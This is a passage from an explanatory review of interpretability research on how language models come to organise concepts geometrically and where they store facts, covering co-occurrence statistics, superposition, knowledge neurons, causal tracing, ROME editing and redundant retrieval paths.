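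The word2vec vectors and Gemma's unembeddings both scored well above a baseline with shuffled words. Both also beat a stricter baseline that shuffled only the fifteen words within each tree. Only 21 starting words had enough descendants for fifteen-word trees, but 144 had enough for seven-word trees, and most of those gave similar results. The pattern in Gemma does not depend on whitening, the rescaling that the right angles in Park and colleagues' study required.

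Nava and Wyart then applied Park and colleagues' test to vectors built from the curve *f* alone. In the four-leaf example, the average of all four vectors is (0.74, 0, 0, 0) and the average of the two plants is (0.74, 0.73, 0, 0), so the step from organism to plant is exactly at right angles to the organism vector. Shared words alone can produce this right angle, so Nava and Wyart followed Park and colleagues in estimating each category from its own random 70 percent of the words. The steps were still nearly at right angles to the parents, though less consistently than in Gemma, and the effect disappeared when they chose the wrong parents.

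So a model built only to match co-occurrence reproduces the geometry that Park and colleagues derived from how a category vector should behave. This makes the geometry much weaker evidence that Gemma has a special mechanism for categories. Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation of word vectors "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". That is fair for word2vec, but for Gemma they have shown only that co-occurrence would be sufficient, not that it was the cause. Their artificial vectors also have the WordNet tree built into them through *f*.

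The match is also much weaker in the middle layers. When Nava and Wyart gave Gemma and a small Llama model single words as input and took the hidden states from halfway through each model, the scores were above the baselines but far below those for unembeddings. The right angles may still be present in these layers, since *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) finds them at every layer, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.72 between parent and child. It is less clear whether pairwise word counts can explain the right angles in the middle layers.

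### Similar words that never meet

Other kinds of geometry have a similar explanation. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives the word arithmetic in which king minus man plus woman is close to queen. The derivation starts from a co-occurrence matrix in which independent attributes, such as sex, each multiply the probabilities. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) consider the months of the year. How often two months co-occur depends mainly on the time between them, so January appears with February and December more often than with August. The eigenvectors of a co-occurrence matrix with this pattern are sine and cosine waves around the year, and plotting the first two against each other gives a circle. The predicted shapes match those in word embeddings and large language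 models.

To test whether co-occurrence causes the circle, Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of one month with another from a matrix of 25,000 words. With vectors of 1,000 dimensions, the circle survived, with the months in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the position of each month can be worked out from its relations to words that are not months. Restoring a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but restoring the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

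The mathematics is the same as in the organism tree. The eigenvalue of the seasonal pattern grows with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion changes only 144 entries, so with a large vocabulary the leading eigenvectors barely change. By the same reasoning, "lion" and "tiger" could have overlapping vectors even if no text mentioned both, as long as both occurred with words such as "prey", "cub" and "paw".

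A language model, unlike word2vec, predicts the next token from everything before it. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the argument to this case by replacing the table of word pairs with a table of contexts and the words that follow them. Concepts then appear as the principal components of that table. If many of the same words can follow two contexts, the model's hidden states for those contexts become similar. However, a long passage almost never occurs twice, so most contexts in the training data have only one next word, and most pairs of contexts have no next word in common.

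### Interference that helps

Co-occurrence may also affect which features overlap in superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments on very small networks, mostly with independent features, so any overlap was noise. The networks kept this noise small by spreading the features' directions apart, for instance into the corners of a pentagon when there were five rare features in two dimensions. They filtered out the remaining noise with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

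Real features are often correlated, and Elhage and colleagues also tested pairs of features that were always active together. With two such pairs in two dimensions, the networks put the members of each pair at right angles, so only features from different pairs overlapped. With three pairs in two dimensions, this was no longer possible, and the networks put the members of each pair side by side. When features were active more often, the networks represented only the sum of the two features in each pair and discarded the difference. Features that were never active together pointed in opposite directions.

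These results partly contradict the idea that related features should overlap. If "lion" and "tiger" tend to occur together, a network with enough room will represent them at right angles, because confusing them would cause errors in texts that mention both. Their representations overlap only when the network does not have enough room.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that the overlap can then be an advantage. Suppose a network stores feature *j* along direction **w**ⱼ and reads each feature with the same vector that it used for writing. Its reconstruction of feature *i* is

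*f̂*ᵢ = ReLU( ‖**w**ᵢ‖² *f*ᵢ + Σ (**w**ᵢ · **w**ⱼ) *f*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ ),

where the sum runs over all the other features and *b*ᵢ is a constant. The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. If the features are independent, the interference says nothing about *f*ᵢ, so the network needs ‖**w**ᵢ‖² close to 1 and a negative *b*ᵢ to suppress false alarms. If the features are correlated, the other features are themselves evidence about feature *i*, and the interference can supply part of the answer.

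A model can use a single dimension to store two words that always occur together, by giving each the one-number vector 0.71, whose square is about 0.5. When both words are present, each word's reconstruction is 0.5 from itself plus 0.5 from its partner, which gives the correct value of 1. Storing the words separately would take two dimensions and vectors of length 1. If one word appeared without its partner, its reconstruction would be only 0.5.

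Sharing representations also requires smaller weights. When *d* features are stored separately, each feature's direction has a length close to 1, so the squared lengths add up to about *d*. If the network instead projects the features onto the *m* dimensions along which they vary most, the total is exactly *m*. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, that is 200 instead of about 10,000. Weight decay, a standard part of training that continually shrinks the weights, therefore favours the shared solution. A tight bottleneck, with few dimensions for many features, also favours it. The shared solution works well only if the data vary mostly along a small number of dimensions, as word counts do.

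Prieto and colleagues tested this on text from Wikipedia. They recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common ones such as prepositions, appeared in each of about 1.6 million passages. They then trained networks with Elhage and colleagues' design to compress and reconstruct these lists. With 200 dimensions, the word vectors formed clusters for categories such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but they came back when training included weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, and a decoder with no ReLU could still reconstruct them almost perfectly.

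The word "Christmas" shows how sharing and filtering combine. On its own, its reconstructed value is only about 0.2, but "December" and other related words push it closer to 1. In 81 percent of the passages that contained "Christmas", the other words improved its reconstruction. If a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancel. The negative constant and the ReLU remove most false alarms from passages that are wintry but not about Christmas. "Beatles", a rarer word, was almost not reconstructed at all without its context.

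Which words share directions depends on their frequency and on the space available. As Prieto and colleagues added dimensions, the months moved towards right angles, while Roman numerals still overlapped in an orderly way. In a simpler experiment with twelve artificial months, a network with fewer than six dimensions arranged them in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve it gave each month its own direction. This agrees with the order that Elhage and colleagues found. Prieto and colleagues add a reason why real text so often leads to clusters instead of pentagons. Language models are probably relatively crowded, because Gemma-2B has about 125 vocabulary tokens per hidden dimension, compared with 50 words per dimension in the tightest Wikipedia network. But reconstructing a list of words is much easier than predicting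 text, and Prieto and colleagues do not claim to have shown that large models share directions in the same way.

### How context moves a concept

The hidden state for "tiger" changes with its context, unlike a word2vec vector. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured the effect of context in 23 models from six families, with 0.4 billion to 32 billion weights. They put around a thousand words into a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five others that prompted the model for the word's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes or general knowledge about it. Subtracting the neutral hidden state from each of the others gives a vector that shows how the context moves the concept.

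The arrows for a given context were not parallel, as they would be if the context added the same component to every word. In the four models that Hu and colleagues examined most closely, no single direction accounted for more than 15 percent of the variation. But the differences between the arrows were related to properties of the words. Words with many close neighbours in word2vec's space tended to move less than others, and the arrows for concrete words tended to be closer to the average direction than those for abstract words. These correlations were modest, mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 in size, but they appeared in all four models.

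Different models also moved the same words in corresponding ways. Hu and colleagues left out a fifth of the words. For each one, they used a Qwen model to find the words that moved most similarly, then took a weighted average of those words' arrows in a Llama, Mistral or Gemma model. This average predicted the missing arrow better than averages with shuffled weights did. The arrows of one large Qwen model agreed more closely with those of models that scored higher on a standard knowledge test, and model size predicted this agreement less well than test scores did.

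In the most important experiment for the statistical account, Hu and colleagues took about 300 words, computed how similar each pair was in each model, and compared these similarities across models. The similarities in two language models matched each other much more closely than they matched those in word2vec or GloVe, which are word embedding models. The two language models also matched more closely when the words were in their real sentences than when they had been scrambled across contexts, and this gap grew in deeper layers. Hu and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence alone cannot explain what the models share.

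The result rules out a simple version of the statistical account, in which a hidden state is little more than a word2vec vector. It fits the weak match that Nava and Wyart found in the middle layers. But it does not show that the shared structure has a source other than text statistics. All 23 models learned to predict broadly similar text, which contains word order and combinations of several words as well as word pairs. Two transformers may also resemble each other because they share design features that word2vec lacks, and the word2vec vectors came from a different body of text, Google News. Scrambling the context is the better control, and it shows that context matters, which is compatible with a theory of single word vectors.

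### Where the accounts differ

Language models learn only from text, so in a loose sense everything in them comes from its statistics. The dispute is about whether related concepts overlap because of pairwise co-occurrence and limited space, or because training favours shared components, which help to compute the right answers. Both accounts predict the right angles in Gemma, so these cannot settle the dispute. Deleting the sentences in which two words appear together is not a decisive test either, as the case of the months shows.

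Prieto and colleagues found structure that forms without any correlation in the data, which is evidence for the functional account. They trained a small network to say in which of eight compass directions one American city lies from another, using 1,000 cities and never repeating a pair. No two cities appeared together more often than chance, so there were no correlations for compression to exploit. The city vectors still encoded positions on the map, accurately enough for a linear probe to locate cities it had not been trained on. Keeping only these coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing only them lowered it to 22 percent, so the network had learned a map because the task required one. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether any structure found in a model matches the correlations in the data, although useful properties and correlated words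 are hard to separate in ordinary text.

The "is a" relation offers another test because it has a direction. Every tiger is a cat, but not every cat is a tiger, while the matrix *M* has the same entry for "tiger, cat" as for "cat, tiger". Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, studied this in mathematics, where definitions determine which kinds of object include which others. For each of 201 concepts, Gangloff averaged a model's activations over texts about it and subtracted the average for all concepts. The resulting vectors reflected how closely two concepts were related but not which one included the other. Simple word counts from the same texts reflected closeness at least as well, and after Gangloff removed what the counts could explain, the vectors no longer reflected closeness.

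The model did, however, represent the direction of the relation. A probe on its activations could tell whether a particular object was an instance of a particular structure, while the same kind of probe failed on the word counts. Co-occurrence therefore explains why the concepts are close but not the direction of the relation between them. The direction could still be learned from text statistics, because Gangloff's counts mostly ignored word order, and "every tiger is a cat" differs from "every cat is a tiger" only in order. Gangloff also found that Park and colleagues' right angles did not hold for these concepts, which have names of several tokens and which the vectors represent through whole texts.

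The accounts also differ on what should happen as training continues. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on artificial languages in which every context has exactly one correct next word. In the simplest one, an input such as "dark red, small circle" always leads to the single label "red circle", which is no more connected to "red square" than to "blue star". Contexts that shared a colour or a shape still got similar hidden states early in training, even though they had no next words in common. In the larger networks, this similarity later faded until contexts with different labels were all about equally far apart.

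So overlap can arise without shared next words, which the theory based on contexts and their continuations does not explain. But "dark red" does occur in inputs for both "red circle" and "red square", so a table of individual words and labels would still connect them. The later fading of the overlap is hard to reconcile with the view that overlap exists because it is useful, at least in a task where a network can eventually memorise every answer. Language models do not reach that stage on ordinary text, where many continuations are possible and the error never falls to zero.

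A cleaner experiment would train a model on text about invented animals, varying the words each animal appears with separately from its properties. Some animals would appear among the same words but behave differently, while others would behave alike but appear among different words. Representations should overlap in the first group if co-occurrence matters, and in the second if the functional account is right. It would also help to test whether the model uses the overlap.

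The two accounts are often compatible, because one concerns how the overlap arises and the other what it does. Karkada and colleagues derive the circle of months from word counts, and also point to evidence that language models use such circles for arithmetic on dates. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas" because the two words are correlated. Even words that these networks reconstructed badly ended up in the right cluster. Similarly, a model that has seen the word "caracal" only a few times could place it among the cats, and generalise to it from other cats, before it can tell a caracal from a lynx.

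## Facts as entries in particular layers and neurons

The most hopeful view of where a language model stores facts is that each one, such as that tigers have stripes, is in certain layers and perhaps certain neurons, where researchers can find and change it. The overlap between related concepts does not show where a fact is stored, but two other findings support this view. An MLP has almost the same mathematical form as a lookup memory, and researchers have rewritten single facts by changing one matrix in one layer. The best-known results date from 2020 to 2024 and come from models that are small by current standards. Later work has confirmed some of them and qualified others.

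### An MLP as a memory

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) examines MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. It calls each neuron's input vector a key and its output vector a value. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) The key matches a pattern in the text, and the value raises the scores of tokens that tend to follow that pattern. The layer adds up the values, each scaled by its neuron's activation.

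This example uses three invented neurons to show how this could store a fact. Suppose the coordinates of the hidden state stand for tiger, coat and food, so the hidden state at the last position of "The tiger's coat has" is (1, 1, 0). For brevity, the table gives each neuron's output vector as the amount it adds to next-token scores.

| Neuron | Input vector | Activation | Output vector | Contribution |
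|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1.5 for "stripes" | 3 for "stripes" |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 for "fur" | 2 for "fur" |
| C | (0, −1, 2) | 0 (from −1) | 1 for "meat" | 0 |

"Stripes" beats "fur" by 3 to 2. For "The lion's coat has", whose vector is (0, 1, 0), neuron A's activation is only 1, and "fur" wins by 2 to 1.5. Without neuron A, the model would also complete the tiger's coat prompt with "fur", but would still complete "The tiger eats", whose vector is (1, 0, 1), with "meat". So it seems fair to say that neuron A stores the tiger's stripes, even though it also responds weakly to lions.

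To see whether real neurons work like this, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they collected the 25 text fragments that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. The patterns mostly concerned wording in the lower layers, such as fragments ending in "substitutes", and more often concerned subject matter in the upper layers, such as television shows.

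The output vectors were less clear-cut. Even in the upper layers, a neuron's highest-scoring token was the next word of its best-matching fragment in at most 3.5 percent of cases. That is thousands of times better than chance, but far below what a list of questions with stored answers would give. A typical text activated 10 to 50 percent of the neurons in a layer. For at least 68 percent of texts, the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its neurons, so the prediction came from combining their outputs.

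Researchers still use the key-value reading. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the neurons of five language models with the features that sparse autoencoders extract from them. The two did about equally well on a standard set of interpretability tests. For example, simple classifiers for properties such as sentiment, applied to the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, reached an accuracy of 0.83 with neurons and 0.85 with autoencoder features. But they also reached 0.80 with the neurons of a randomly initialised network, so this test is weak evidence of what a model has learned.

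### Knowledge neurons

If neurons are memory cells, researchers should be able to find the ones that hold a given fact. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) tried this in BERT, a 12-layer model from Google that fills in blanks in text. They expressed each fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, in several different sentences with the answer left blank. For each neuron, they increased the activation from zero to its normal value in small steps and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They then kept only the neurons that scored highly for most of the sentences, which should exclude those that respond to a particular wording.

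Dai and colleagues identified an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Setting these neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29 percent, and doubling them raised it by 31 percent. They also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the neurons' output vectors and adding a multiple of the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34 percent of cases, compared with none when they changed random neurons.

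The figure of about four neurons partly reflects the method, because Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average for each relation was between two and five. Suppressing these neurons also left most of the right answer's probability intact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar and found one BERT neuron for singular words like "this" and another for plural words like "these". Suppressing the neurons shifted the probabilities but reversed the model's choice between singular and plural in at most 5.2 percent of cases. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which can precede a singular noun but more often precedes a plural one, so the neuron seems to reflect co-occurrence as well as grammar. Niu and colleagues call the thesis that MLP neurons store knowledge "at best, an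 oversimplification", which seems right if the thesis means that a handful of neurons contain a whole fact.

A fact can still be localised if its neurons are also used for other facts. If one fact is in neurons A and B and another is in A and C, each has a definite place. BERT has 36,864 MLP neurons, and Dai and colleagues examined 27,738 facts, so at four neurons per fact, each neuron would be used for about three facts on average. They found that two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09.

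### Tracing a fact to a layer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for layers instead of neurons. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its hidden states. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer. In the restored run, they keep the noise but replace one hidden state with its clean version. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that hidden state carries information that the answer depends on.

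Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. The researchers had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, just before the prediction, but not this early. Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6.

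In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state while holding the later MLPs at the same position to their corrupted outputs. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring states in higher layers still did, so the answer evidently depended on the MLPs in between. They hypothesize that these MLPs look up facts about the subject, which attention in higher layers then copies to the end of the prompt.

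### Rewriting one fact

To test this hypothesis, Meng and colleagues tried to write a new fact into a single middle layer. They treated the second matrix of its MLP, *W*, as a memory that turns a key *k* into a value *v* = *Wk*. The key is the pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token, so a fact's location is a direction across all the neurons in the layer. Kowshik and Feucht explain in *Factual Association* (2024) that such a matrix can recall every stored pair perfectly if the keys are at right angles to each other and have length 1. The matrix can also store more pairs than this condition allows, with some error in recall.

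The method, rank-one model editing or ROME, needs a key *k*\* for the subject and a value *v*\* for the new fact. The key is an average over texts in which the subject follows different random words. An optimisation procedure finds a value that makes the model give the new answer without changing its general description of the subject. The edited matrix is then

*Ŵ* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

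The first bracket is the correction, the difference between the value the layer should produce and the value it produces now. The rest of the added term determines how much of the correction each input receives. The subject's own key receives a share of exactly 1. The matrix *C* keeps the shares of other keys small. It records how the activations of different neurons vary together, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text.

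This removes interference in the same way as in the earlier example, where "cat" was read separately from "happy". Suppose the memory has only two keys, (1, 0) for "lion" and (0.6, 0.8) for "tiger". Without *C*, "tiger" would receive 0.6 of any correction intended for "lion", and adding *C* reduces that to zero. A real layer has far more keys than dimensions, and no choice of *C* can protect all of them.

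Meng and colleagues tested their method by inserting 7,500 false statements one at a time, restoring the original weights before each edit. After almost every edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, as it did for 96.4 percent of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose correct answer was still the old one, the old answer was more probable in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 78.1 percent before any edit and 40.4 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. After they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, for instance, the model wrote that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister, but it did not describe the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor. Editing knowledge neurons made the new answer more probable in only 28.7 percent of cases, hardly more than the 22.2 percent in the unedited model.

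ROME's edits generalised best in the middle layers and at the subject's last token, roughly the location that causal tracing had identified. This is the strongest single piece of evidence that facts are stored in particular places. But a successful edit shows only that a layer can hold a fact, not that training had stored it there. Kowshik and Feucht cite later work by Hase and colleagues in which causal tracing did not identify the best layer to edit. Niu and colleagues found that many edits did not carry over to synonyms or to the same fact stated in reverse. ROME is now better seen as a way to make a model produce a particular association than as proof of where the model had stored its knowledge.

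### From the subject to the answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) divides a model's recall of a stored fact into three stages, based on about 1,200 facts in each of two models, GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J.

In the first stage, the early MLPs add information about the subject to the hidden state at its last token. To read this information, the researchers applied the unembeddings to hidden states before the last layer, as if the computation ended there. At layer 40 of the 48 layers in GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Switching off early MLPs at the subject's last token reduced that share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention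 there reduced it by less than 30 percent.

The second stage brings information about the relation, such as "is owned by", to the last position of the prompt. In the third, attention at that position extracts the answer from the subject's hidden state. Geva and colleagues established this order by blocking attention from the last position to different parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent, and this effect peaked in later layers than the effect of blocking attention to the other words.

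The third stage complicates the idea that facts are stored in the MLPs. For 68 percent of the prompts, the answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer. In about 30 percent of these extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39 percent in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head already linked the subject to the answer. Some facts may therefore be stored partly in attention weights, which would still be a specific location, but not the one Meng and colleagues proposed.

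In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) looked more closely at how the answer emerges at the last position, mainly in Pythia-2.8B, a research model. They measured how much each attention head and MLP added to the score of every possible answer. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads used information from the subject and raised the scores of tokens such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others used information from the relation and raised the scores of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. A third group did both, and the MLPs also raised the scores of many countries.

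If the subject heads add 2 each to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 each to "Italy" and "Spain", "Italy" has the highest total, 4, although neither group favored it over its other candidate. The subject heads can also raise answers that don't fit the question. One of them raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asked for a country. This differs from a simple reading of the three stages, in which the relation selects one fact and the model ignores the rest. A component that raises the right answer also may not hold the fact, because a head that raises every country will raise "Italy" too. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on training, based its set of test facts partly on the one from this study.

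The general outline of recall has held up, but the claim that facts are stored mostly in early MLPs now looks specific to some model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing and blocking experiments on 17 models. In GPT and LLaMA models, the early MLPs again had strong effects at the subject's last token. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, early attention had the larger effect in two of the three tests. In the third, holding early attention in its corrupted state made little difference. Choe and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of that test, since switching the attention layers off completely did reduce the number of relevant answers.

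### Specialisation in newer models

The best recent evidence for localisation is about sets of neurons much larger than four. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, compared 20 open models, including several generations of LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma. They chose 525 people, places, events and other topics from Wikipedia and wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each. For every topic, they found the MLP neurons whose average activation differed most between its ten questions and 50 questions on other topics. They then set a fixed proportion of these neurons to zero in every layer after the fifth and tested the model again. The specialisation score is

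(accuracy on other topics − accuracy on the chosen topic) / original accuracy,

where both accuracies in the numerator are from after the neurons were switched off, and the difference counts as positive either way. Hong and colleagues averaged it over five proportions, from 10 to 50 percent. If knowledge of a topic is in neurons that other topics do not need, the model forgets that topic and little else, and the score is high.

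Across the 20 models, the score correlated strongly with accuracy on the questions (0.92). Among the Qwen1.5 models, it rose from 0.019 with 0.5 billion weights to 0.184 with 14 billion. A weak model has less accuracy to lose, which might produce some of this pattern, but probably not most of it. Random guessing among the four options gives an accuracy of 0.25, so if other topics were unaffected, the smaller Qwen model, with an accuracy of 0.61, could score up to 0.59, and the larger one, with 0.82, up to 0.70. Both models score far below these limits, and the score increases almost tenfold, much more than the limit does.

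The difference between topics was greatest when Hong and colleagues switched off up to about 20 percent of the neurons, so a topic depends on a large group of neurons rather than a few. In both models they checked, the difference was also clearer for topics with many Wikipedia page views, which presumably appear more often in training data. So a model may have a fairly distinct set of neurons for tigers but no such set for the rusty-spotted cat.

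A correlation does not show that specialisation helps, so Hong and colleagues trained two models further on texts about ten of the popular topics, updating only the output vectors of certain MLP neurons. The table shows the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions after this training.

| Neurons trained | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| All | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Those most active for the topic | 0.67 | 0.77 |
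| All except those | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Random set of the same size | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Training the neurons that were already most active for a topic worked best in both models, even better than training all of them. This fits the idea that new knowledge is easier to use when it is stored with related knowledge. Hong and colleagues take it as evidence that specialisation improves performance, but with ten topics and reported ranges of ±0.1 to ±0.3, the differences could be noise. Qwen2's specialisation score also rose only from 0.124 to 0.133, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from specialisation and how much from choosing good neurons to train.

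Knowledge can also come before specialisation. Hong and colleagues tested OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, at ten stages of its training. Between steps 310,000 and 510,000, it became noticeably better at answering the questions while its specialisation score stayed below 0.1. Clear specialisation appeared only from step 610,000. Further training can evidently sort facts into distinct places after the model has learned to recall them.

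Hakimi and colleagues followed components of an earlier OLMo model through training. They took 40 snapshots and, for 160 facts, worked backwards from each predicted token to find the attention heads and MLPs that contributed to it. They then sorted these components by whether they helped with most tokens, with subjects and answers, with the answers for one relation, or with the answer to a single fact. The number of active heads rose during training from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Heads that helped with most tokens were the most common at first, but heads for one relation increased from 8 to 78 and heads for single facts from 11 to 99.

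Heads for single facts did not keep their roles for long. Of the heads that had this role in the last snapshot or the finished model, only about a fifth had it in both, although more than two thirds of training separated the two. Many had been inactive before and became inactive again. The MLPs were more stable, as one would expect if MLPs store facts and attention mainly moves them around. But if a head's role can change while the model still answers correctly, a map of where the model's facts are may be accurate for only one stage of training.

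## Facts as spread over many layers and stored more than once

A model can hold a fact in more than one place in two ways. The fact may be spread out, so that several layers each supply a part and the model needs all of them, or stored redundantly, so that any one of several sets of weights is enough. Suppose a model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German" only if that token's score exceeds 4, the score of "English". If two layers each add 2.5 to "German", the total is 5, and removing either layer makes the answer wrong. If each layer adds 5, the answer is wrong only when both are removed. An experimenter who removes one layer at a time will therefore detect the layers' role in the first case but not in the second.

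Researchers have found signs that facts are spread over many layers and that they are stored more than once. Either would undermine the idea that each fact is stored in one place. The evidence that facts are spread out is stronger.

### Editing away from the traced layer

The best argument that a fact is stored in a single location was that causal tracing and rank-one editing (ROME), averaged over many facts, pointed to roughly the same middle layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the two methods also agree for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion weights) completed correctly and traced each one through the MLP layers. Then they used ROME at nine different layers to replace each fact with a false one.

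ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit layers 4 to 9, but for many facts the tracing effect was strongest in other layers. Editing still worked. ROME scored 0.99 on average at layer 6 and above 0.96 at every other layer except the last, on a scale where 1 means the new answer has become certain. At layer 6, facts with a stronger tracing effect were very slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero.

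The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent. The gain was small partly because nearly every edit outside the last layer succeeded, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and edit success was clearest in an artificial task that copied the set-up of tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's embeddings.

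They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". A large enough change in one layer can override what the others have added to the hidden state. Tracing shows where the hidden states carry the information during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. The result does not show that GPT-J stores anything twice, because a change in one layer could override a fact stored only in another.

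### Several paths to one answer

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, directly tested how many layers a model needs to retrieve one fact. For example, they asked which layers have to process the tokens of Angela Merkel's name before the model can answer "German" to a prompt about her mother tongue.

The first step is to find where this processing can stop. Locking copies the name's hidden states from a given layer into all higher layers, so the name gets no further processing. Locking too early makes the model predict something useless, such as "The". In the example, layer 9 is the earliest layer at which the name can be locked and the model still answers "German".

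A second operation, isolating, tests whether some of the layers up to that point are enough on their own to produce the answer. The first chosen layer receives the name's embeddings, and each later one receives the output of the chosen layer before it. The skipped layers in between receive hidden states from a different prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English". If the model still answers "German", the skipped layers were not necessary, because anything they passed on was about Gates.

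A greedy search then builds a path through the model, starting from the embeddings and making the longest jump that preserves the right answer. Jumping to layer 5 makes the model output "English", but jumping to layer 4 works. From layer 4, the longest successful jump is to layer 8. The search ends when the name needs no more processing. Hochman and colleagues call the path minimal because every layer in it is necessary, although a shorter path may exist.

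They ran the search on 2,000 prompts for each of two models. In the table, path lengths include the embedding as a step, and layer numbers start at zero.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Mean length of main path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Mean last layer of main path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip a layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Mean number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 2.0 |
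| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Mean last layer of alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

A single layer was rarely enough in either model. The word "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen better than Llama, since two thirds of Llama's main paths were unbroken runs of early layers. A path may also include layers that don't store the fact. Hochman and colleagues allow that some layers may combine "Angela" and "Merkel" or convert information into a form that later layers can use, so only one or two steps in a six-step path may retrieve anything about Merkel's language.

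A further test supports the view that recall is spread out. The researchers copied the path's final hidden state into every layer above the end of the path, and made everything below that point about the other person. If the final state contained everything the model needed, the answer should have survived, but it was lost in 44.5 percent of cases in Llama and 56.1 percent in Qwen. In those cases, later positions evidently needed information from several stages of the name's processing.

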